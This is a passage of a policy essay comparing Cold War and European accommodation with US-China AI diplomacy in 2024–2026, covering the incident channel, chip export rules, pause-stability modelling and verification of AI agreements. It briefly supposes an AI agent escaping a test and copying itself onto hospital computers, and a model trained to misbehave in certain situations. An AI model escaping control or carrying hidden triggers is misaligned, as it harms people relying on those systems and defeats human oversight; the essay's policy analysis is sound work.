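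The six governments began cooperating before they had settled their quarrels. France still controlled the Saar, a German-speaking coal region, when Schuman and Adenauer signed the treaty in 1951, and the two men exchanged letters that left the region's status open. The Saar's voters rejected a special European status in 1955, and the region joined West Germany in 1957. In this case cooperation and accommodation advanced together, and each probably made the other easier.

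Later results were mixed. The French parliament rejected a common European army in 1954. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the governments refused. But the same six countries had founded the European Economic Community in 1957, and by 2013 its successor, the European Union, had 28 members, many with a common currency. In 2020 the EU's members agreed to borrow €750 billion together, more than half of it for grants, and much of the money went to the countries the pandemic had hit hardest.

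Many Europeans now tell pollsters that they feel European as well as French or Polish, but very few feel only European. The European Union's ordinary budget is about one per cent of its members' income, and the members keep their own armies. When Britain voted to leave in 2016, nobody suggested using force to stop it, as Lincoln had against the seceding Southern states in 1861. The EU is much less than a European state. Yet French and German soldiers do not plan to fight each other, and this peace came about without the single authority that Morgenthau considered indispensable.

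In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called a group of countries a security community if their people had stopped expecting to settle disputes by war. They found that countries could form such a community while keeping separate governments, as Norway and Sweden had, and that these communities were often easier to create and maintain than full unions. Morgenthau could object that nothing guarantees that these communities will last, but by his own account of civil war, states have no such guarantee either.

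But western Europeans had help from the United States, which gave about $13 billion in Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952, pressed the French and Germans to work together, and kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers on the continent. France could allow German industry to recover because American troops protected France from a German attack. Western Europeans also had Niebuhr's common enemy, in this case the Soviet Union. In later editions of *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau interpreted the European communities as a new French response to the old problem of Germany's greater strength. France could not match that strength, so it tried to make it harmless by sharing control of it.

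American protection does not fully explain western European integration. Greece and Turkey joined NATO together in 1952 and had the same protector and the same enemy, but they built no significant common institutions and came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. The western Europeans also kept integrating after the Soviet threat had gone. Protection seems to have been close to necessary at the start, and the shared institutions then did much to sustain integration.

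This makes Europe an awkward model for the world. The French could risk trusting the Germans because a stronger power would protect them if they were wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union had no stronger power above them, and accommodation was meant to lead to the creation of one.

### What the superpowers built together

The United States and the Soviet Union made little effort to build a community by European standards. Even in 1979, a good year for trade, the Soviet Union bought only about two per cent of American exports. Around 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States on exchange programmes between 1958 and 1988, out of a population that reached more than 280 million.

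Some of those visitors mattered, however. Alexander Yakovlev spent a year at Columbia University in 1958 and later became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers on reform. Scientists from both countries had met regularly since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In July 1986 an American environmental group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, more than a year before the two governments agreed to inspect each other's missiles. These specialists trusted one another more than their governments trusted each other, but there were only a few thousand of them, and they depended on a leader who was willing to listen.

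The campaign against smallpox was the most successful example of functionalism. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the decisive phase, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Soviet laboratories were secretly preparing the virus as a weapon in the same years. The cooperation between Soviet and American doctors helped save millions of lives but had no visible effect on what the Soviet military was willing to do.

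Washington and Moscow did develop a set of rules between them. They did not use nuclear weapons, did not try to move European frontiers by force, avoided direct combat, and worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the scholar Hedley Bull used the term "international society" for states that recognise common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. The term fairly describes the relationship between Washington and Moscow by the 1970s, at least in Europe. A world community in Morgenthau's sense would have required ordinary Americans and Russians to feel some loyalty to each other, and to expect something like justice from a body that included both.

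The end of the Cold War removed most of the conflict that he thought stood in the way. American money helped Russia dismantle thousands of warheads, Russia joined the club of leading industrial democracies, and astronauts from both countries began living together on a space station. But the two peoples developed no common loyalty. NATO expanded towards Russia, Russia turned authoritarian, and in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States armed the Ukrainians. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. If accommodation caused community, some sense of community should have been visible after 1991.

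Germany and Poland had a much worse history, and settled their border in 1970 and again in 1990. Poland could then join institutions that Germany already belonged to, and it entered NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004. In December 2007 the two countries stopped checking passports along the Oder, the river that Stalin had made their frontier. Both have since brought back some checks because of migration, but neither is worried about the other's army.

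## American and Chinese diplomacy over AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in 2024, with much more modest aims than Germany and Poland had. They have agreed to meet, to set up a channel for warnings, and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. They have not signed a treaty on AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and afterwards published separate accounts. According to these, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making rules. *Keeping the genie bottled*, by the Chinese scholars Sun and Zhang (2024), called the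 exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* was less positive, describing the officials as "setting up the table" and noting that they left without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, that November. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Geneva talks produced this agreement.

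Washington gave up little by agreeing to the sentence, since the Pentagon had published the same policy in 2022. The sentence covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the software that might warn a president of an attack or recommend targets, and neither government offered the other a way to check its compliance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as modest, which seems fair, though Biden and Xi had ruled out one specific use of AI. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

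### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the trip. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a "dialogue". That is a weaker commitment than a protocol, which would normally contain procedures that both sides had to follow. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that nobody had signed anything.

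The two governments also described their wider relationship differently. Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in their accounts of the summit, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September China had added "respect" before those two words in the Chinese text, a word that in Chinese diplomacy usually means leaving Taiwan and the Communist Party's rule alone.

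### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. He proposed that the two governments warn each other about AI incidents, and the negotiators kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape human control (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

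On 24 September, the day of his main talks with Xi, Trump lowered expectations. He wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position, in a statement reprinted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards that day and wanted AI kept "under human control".

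At the end of the visit, the White House published the American account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
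| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese ministry kept calling it AI. The difference is harmless because everyone knows what both names refer to, but neither government defined an "incident", which matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

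Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington had also asked the G20, the group of leading economies, not to govern AI.

### How the warning channel might work

Suppose an AI agent at an American company breaks out of a test and starts copying itself onto other people's computers, some of them in Chinese hospitals. For the channel to help, five things have to happen:

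1. The company notices and tells the American government.

2. American officials decide that the event counts as an incident.

3. They send a warning while the Chinese can still disconnect the hospitals.

4. The warning contains enough technical detail to be useful.

5. Chinese officials believe it, and don't treat the intrusion as an American attack.

American officials would have reasons to hesitate at each point. A warning would embarrass the company and might reveal how capable its unreleased model was. If the agent turned out to be harmless, the disclosure would have gained them nothing. Chinese officials would face the same choice if a Chinese model escaped, so the two governments need to decide beforehand what they must report and how soon.

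Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told a Chinese state-media commentary account that they had run out of time for such details in September and planned to take them up in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), by 玉渊谭天, proposed that the two sides start by agreeing on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. This agenda goes well beyond the September texts.

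In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a looser plan, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times: *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated that they would set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

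Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel or what will follow an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed this out two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is also unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met without publicity in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

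### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting of the year. They issued no joint text on AI, and accounts of what they agreed overlap only a little.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the official Chinese account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI and ensure that it is always under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua did not mention military AI.

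In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

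These are three different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the third would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. "Involved" is also vague, because a soldier with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice is involved in it. The United States might not have to change much under any of the three, since a Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in 2012. Xi's general remark about human control fits what Bessent described, so the two men may well have discussed it. But Bessent was presenting the trip's achievements to an American audience, and his account isn't enough to show what Xi thinks he accepted.

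The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's article, quotes Trump telling NBC that he and Xi thought minimum guardrails were good to have. It also quotes him as saying, "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua reported no such agreement, and Bessent did not use the phrase in the remarks that Reuters quoted. Even if the quotation is accurate, Trump described only an attitude, with no defined rule that a government could break.

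Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, although he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The two positions leave room for agreements between Washington and Beijing, but much less room for a worldwide agreement.

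### The chip rule and China's response

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to computing power. The limits took effect on the day the two presidents met.

The United States already restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies had got round this by renting time on such chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) explains that overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China must also obtain a licence within 90 days, and that American officials will judge each application separately. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold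 as 12 million units of TPP, the American government's measure of processing power. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny number for a leading AI company.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). The commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened unspecified countermeasures if it refused. The ministry also accused the Americans of departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

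That accusation is hard to support from the published texts. None of the eight points China listed in September mentions chips, which the negotiators had deliberately left out. The Chinese ministry could appeal only to general language about stability, respect and reciprocity. Nixon and Brezhnev's Basic Principles of 1972 led to the same kind of quarrel. Trump and Xi have now agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, but they are likely to repeat the argument unless the plan deals with chips.

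The rule followed an October order by the United States that its civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products. China had protested that order too (People's Daily Online, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport, evidently because he valued the relationship more than a protest, much as Brezhnev had received Nixon after the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours.

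Morgenthau would not have objected to pressure as such, but a threat helps a negotiator only if the other side can do something to avoid it. The Commerce Department did not offer to lift the rule in return for a Chinese concession. Bessent told his interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and no Chinese concession is likely to change that aim. The rule may well slow Chinese companies down, but it has so far gained the United States nothing in negotiations.

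### Private talks and a missing text

Morgenthau wanted negotiators to bargain in private and publish the result. The American and Chinese negotiators have mostly kept their bargaining private. Bessent did describe the alert system to reporters before China had answered, which could have made accepting it look like giving in, but China agreed within a week.

The two governments have been much worse at publishing results. The public record of the September agreement on AI is about three sentences from each government. The understanding on military AI has no published text, so Congress can't examine it and a Chinese general can't look it up. Morgenthau's defence of secret talks doesn't cover an agreement that stays unpublished.

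Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Morgenthau, who preferred to rely on professional diplomats, would have found this alarming. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the new stability last (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The AI dialogue would be a good example of such contacts if officials held it regularly.

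### Two governments or many

The United States and China have handled voting as Morgenthau advised. They have made their AI agreements with each other rather than in an assembly where one of them could be outvoted. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote.

The United States and China disagree about whether their bilateral talks should lead to something wider. The Chinese state-media account that set out November's agenda called for more countries to have a voice, and Xi has asked for common international rules, which Trump's government rejects. Morgenthau's reasoning supports the American preference at this stage, because a rule on the most advanced AI would achieve little without the consent of the two countries that lead in building it. But bilateral talks exclude other countries with a stake in the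 outcome. The chip rule affects data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and elsewhere, and those governments took no part in the Manhattan talks.

### AI, trade and Taiwan

It is harder to tell whether the two governments have split their quarrel into separate issues, as Morgenthau faulted the League for doing with its agenda items. At first sight they have handled the issues together. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that the September talks on AI took place inside the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The same negotiators were dealing with tariffs, and in the foreign ministry's list AI comes between drug smuggling and a loan of pandas.

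Sitting at the same table, however, is useful only if the negotiators can trade one thing for another. They have excluded chips, which are what China most obviously wants from the United States in this field. Experts disagree about whether that is wise:

- MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical methods, with export controls off the table. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with real technical experts, a lesson they draw from Geneva.

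- Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics, thinks Washington should consider looser export controls in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI safety, according to Domino Theory.

- Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Domino Theory also quotes, warns that it will be harder to hold technical talks if the United States publicly presents Chinese progress as illicit.

MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about the next few months. Both countries gain from better tests and faster warnings whatever happens to chips, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both gained from a hotline. Mallaby's approach matters more if either side wants the other to give something up, since China has little reason to accept limits while the United States offers nothing in return.

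Bundling also carries a risk that Morgenthau said less about. If AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, they may stop when trade relations get worse, and the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. A dispute over Taiwan could do more damage. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan and asked the American side to avoid "major setbacks", and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China could suspend the AI dialogue too.

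### What the agreements require

Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI consists of channels for officials to talk and statements of what each government intends, neither of which obliges a government to act differently.

| Agreement | Who has announced it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Both governments | Nothing after the meeting |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments | People must make the decision to use them |
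| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Both governments | Officials must meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | They must set it up, but have announced no duty to use it |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent | People must be involved, at least in major operations |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump, in an interview | Undefined |

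Only the promises on nuclear weapons and military decisions concern what a government does with AI. Both are political commitments, with no inspections and no penalties for breaking them. The nuclear promise is stronger because both governments published it in nearly the same words, so each can quote it back to the other, as Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki accords. China could deny the military promise without contradicting Xinhua's account.

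The incident channel could be more useful than either, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the telephone line was working. In September 2026 the two armed forces were still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, specified the equipment and the cities through which the cable would run. A short document naming the offices at each end of the AI channel and setting a deadline for reporting would be a real commitment, and it would not require either country to slow its research.

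The chip rule is the most binding measure of the period, and no Chinese official agreed to it. Companies that ignore it face penalties under American law. The October ban on Chinese AI in American agencies is also binding. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States changed what companies and officials could do with AI more by acting alone than by negotiating with China.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the truce. Neither government has announced a new agreement on AI for the meeting. Since Washington wants the G20 itself to leave AI alone, the two delegations would probably have to agree on rules for the incident channel in private talks.

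## Whether accommodation can work for advanced AI

Circumstances helped Washington and Moscow to limit their nuclear weapons, probably more than the negotiators noticed. Five conditions mattered most:

1. Each government could protect what it needed most without taking it from the other.

2. The balance of weapons changed slowly enough for diplomats to finish a treaty before it was out of date.

3. Each side could observe most of what the other was doing.

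4. The two governments owned the weapons, so they could carry out what they had signed.

5. Neither could win the Cold War by hiding a few dozen warheads.

None of these five conditions held perfectly for nuclear weapons. MIRVs changed the balance while the SALT delegations were still negotiating, and a submarine captain off Cuba might have started a nuclear war without asking Moscow. But advanced AI meets all five less well.

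### What an AI sphere of influence could be

In divided Europe, each power mainly needed safety from attack, and a line through Germany could provide it for both. The nearest equivalent for AI is that neither the United States nor China wants the other to dominate it with much stronger systems. These interests are compatible as long as neither country gets far ahead. But Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to stay in second place permanently. If both governments treat their position in the race as a vital interest, Morgenthau's only advice is to redefine those interests, perhaps as safety from domination.

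If they managed that, they might try to draw a line between spheres according to whose models are used where, but American companies have already made this difficult. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called the adoption a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models.

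A sphere of influence made of chips and data centres would mean more than one made of models. When a San Francisco company runs a Chinese model on American chips, it is hard to say whose sphere the company belongs to. Beijing can't switch the model off, so it has less hold over the company than a supplier who could cut off service. Beijing might still have some hidden influence if the developer had trained the model to misbehave in certain situations. American influence over a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips is much easier to recognise, because Washington can refuse to license the next shipment. The United States has begun to mark out a sphere of chips and data centres through its export rules, but China has not accepted it.

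Even if the powers agreed on AI spheres, each would still have to worry about what the other did at home. Spheres of influence were supposed to make that unnecessary, and this was the main virtue of the line through Germany. Soviet troops in Poland posed little direct threat to Ohio, but an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could be running on computers in Ohio the same day.

Narrower forms of separation look more useful. The two governments could promise to keep their AI agents out of each other's nuclear command systems and power grids. Each could also keep the other's models out of its own armed forces without needing the other's permission.

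### Bargaining while the balance moves

The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years. Missile silos also take a long time to build, so apart from the new multiple warheads, the nuclear balance at the end still resembled the one at the start.

The best public evidence on how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one of the leading American developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October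 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Lorica, the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

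If the doubled pace continued, AI would make five years of progress at the old rate during talks as long as SALT's. Even at 1.4 times the old rate, it would make three and a half years' worth. A treaty that listed forbidden abilities could be obsolete before anyone signed it. A duty to report an escaped agent within an hour would last much longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. Limits on computing power would fall in between, since the two sides could agree to revise the numbers at fixed dates.

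Secrecy makes the problem worse. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern for a company. But Chinese officials who read the report learn that an American laboratory is accelerating without learning exactly what the evidence is, and they may well assume the worst.

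### How long a pause could last

The balance would keep moving even if both governments agreed to stop. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their most advanced models, but they continue their safety research and keep adding chips. Either can secretly start again. The agreement lasts only while each side has time to discover such a breach and respond, and Gan works out when that time becomes too short:

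1. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. Borrowed ideas close a fixed share of the gap each month, so they help less as the gap narrows. If the gap is *G*, borrowing closes a share *δ* of it each month, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, it draws level with a halted leader after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. In Gan's example, where research also speeds up, this takes 12 months, or twice the original lead.

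2. During the pause the gap stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore needs only 8.61 months to draw level. After two years it needs only 5.74.

3. For each country, Gan sets the value of mutual compliance at 2.5, of successful cheating at 3.2 and of an open race at 1.0. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. With a probability *p* of discovery, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). This is no better than complying once *p* reaches about 32 per cent.

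4. If monitoring finds a breach at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383, so the two countries need twice as much monitoring if they have half as much time.

5. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. With that much monitoring they need at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, in which to catch a cheat.

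6. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to draw level | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
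| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, complying is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from racing, although the follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began.

Gan chose the values as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a date to plan around. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would end in month 10.9. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. China has far less computing power than the United States, so the original example fits the present better, but the gap could close.

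In the model, a lead also counts as decisive as soon as the follower draws level. In the example, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the leader is still first to reach the end point, AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The monitoring in step 4 only makes cheating a bad bet. About two-thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed, which may not reassure a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

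The leader's threat to restart the race can also fail if a race is very dangerous. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. When Gan raises this to 80 per cent, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than join the race, so the threat isn't credible. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made the race survivable enough. Cold War strategists had a similar problem with threats to start a nuclear war over Berlin.

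The basic mechanism doesn't depend on these numbers. As chips accumulate, each side has less time to respond to a breach, and in Gan's tests the agreement ends sooner if computing power grows faster. Negotiators would therefore do well to limit how many chips each country adds as well as how it uses them. They could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which in the example makes complying more valuable and keeps the agreement going until month 25.5.

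### What inspectors could check

Satellites could count Soviet missile silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. Similarly, large data centres are hard to hide, but from the outside, chips answering customers' questions look much like chips training a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into checking that declared chips are doing what their owners report and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

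The table draws on their work and on Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Method | When governments could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | At once | They need access to the data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | After a little preparation | Loyal accomplices may keep quiet or lie well |
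| National intelligence agencies | At once, without permission | Other countries can't easily confirm their findings |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | After more research | Strong versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Power meters, with trusted computers to re-run samples of the work | After more research | Owners might fake the records |
| Security features inside the chips | After more research, and perhaps after replacing many chips | Governments must trust the manufacturer |

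Washington and Beijing could therefore find out fairly soon where most of the chips are, if they let each other's inspectors in. Checking what the chips are doing without exposing company secrets would take longer. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology, and whistleblowers would help with both tasks. As Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, governments that trusted none of the devices could still switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it. They would, however, lose any income from those chips.

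Preparation has been slow. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Twenty months later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* still put the tools for a full agreement one to two years away. Governments could fund this work now without deciding whether they want a treaty. Chinese and Western researchers are at least discussing verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in late November that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

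Inspectors may never be able to check some promises. The INF inspectors knew that a missile was gone once they had seen someone cut it up, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. According to Barnett, the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could be sure that an owner had deleted every copy. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, so a ban on training is much easier to check than a ban on keeping or using an existing model.

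Military data centres are another obstacle, because a government may refuse to let its rival's inspectors into one even if it has nothing to hide there. Soviet leaders likewise refused inspections across nearly all their territory until the 1980s.

### Who controls the models

In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) described two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. Leading American companies have since made voluntary commitments to the White House. But private firms build the models and have commercial reasons to move quickly whatever diplomats agree. Brezhnev did not face this problem when he negotiated arms limits, because the Soviet state owned its missile factories.

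The American government has more power than this suggests. It can license exports, and a single order stopped its civilian agencies from using Chinese AI. It could also regulate domestic training if Congress and the president wanted to. Hardware is even easier to control because only a few companies design the best chips and only a few factories can make them.

A model is much harder to control once its developer has published it. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could regain it. They could reverse the political influence of AI companies or another state's refusal to admit inspectors, but would find it difficult to collect chips that had spread around the world. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. This matters especially for Chinese policy because several of China's leading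 companies publish their models' weights. Beijing could stop a future release, but it can't recall the copies that American companies are already running.

### What a cheat could gain

By the 1970s each superpower had so many nuclear weapons that neither could have disarmed the other by hiding a few dozen extra warheads. This made imperfect inspections acceptable. Advanced AI might be different, because a small lead could grow if the leading system helped to design its successor.

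The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks inspectors could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped to write the project's proposal. The group estimates that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. If so, cheating on this scale would gain the country little.

The ten-year estimate depends on progress in algorithms. Barnett cites studies in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After about four years at the slow rate, or one at the fast rate, hidden chips amounting to 1.5 per cent of the total (about a sixty-seventh) could do what all of today's chips can do now. The estimate could still hold, because openly run projects could use the same ideas and stay ahead. But if those projects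 had paused, a cheat that kept improving its algorithms in secret could become dangerous much sooner.

Governments would also have to decide how to respond to suspected cheating. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open question, including which more expensive checks might follow an initial alarm, such as sending in inspectors or going through computer logs. The two governments should settle these procedures in advance, because in Gan's example a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

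### Arms control, a halt or a managed race

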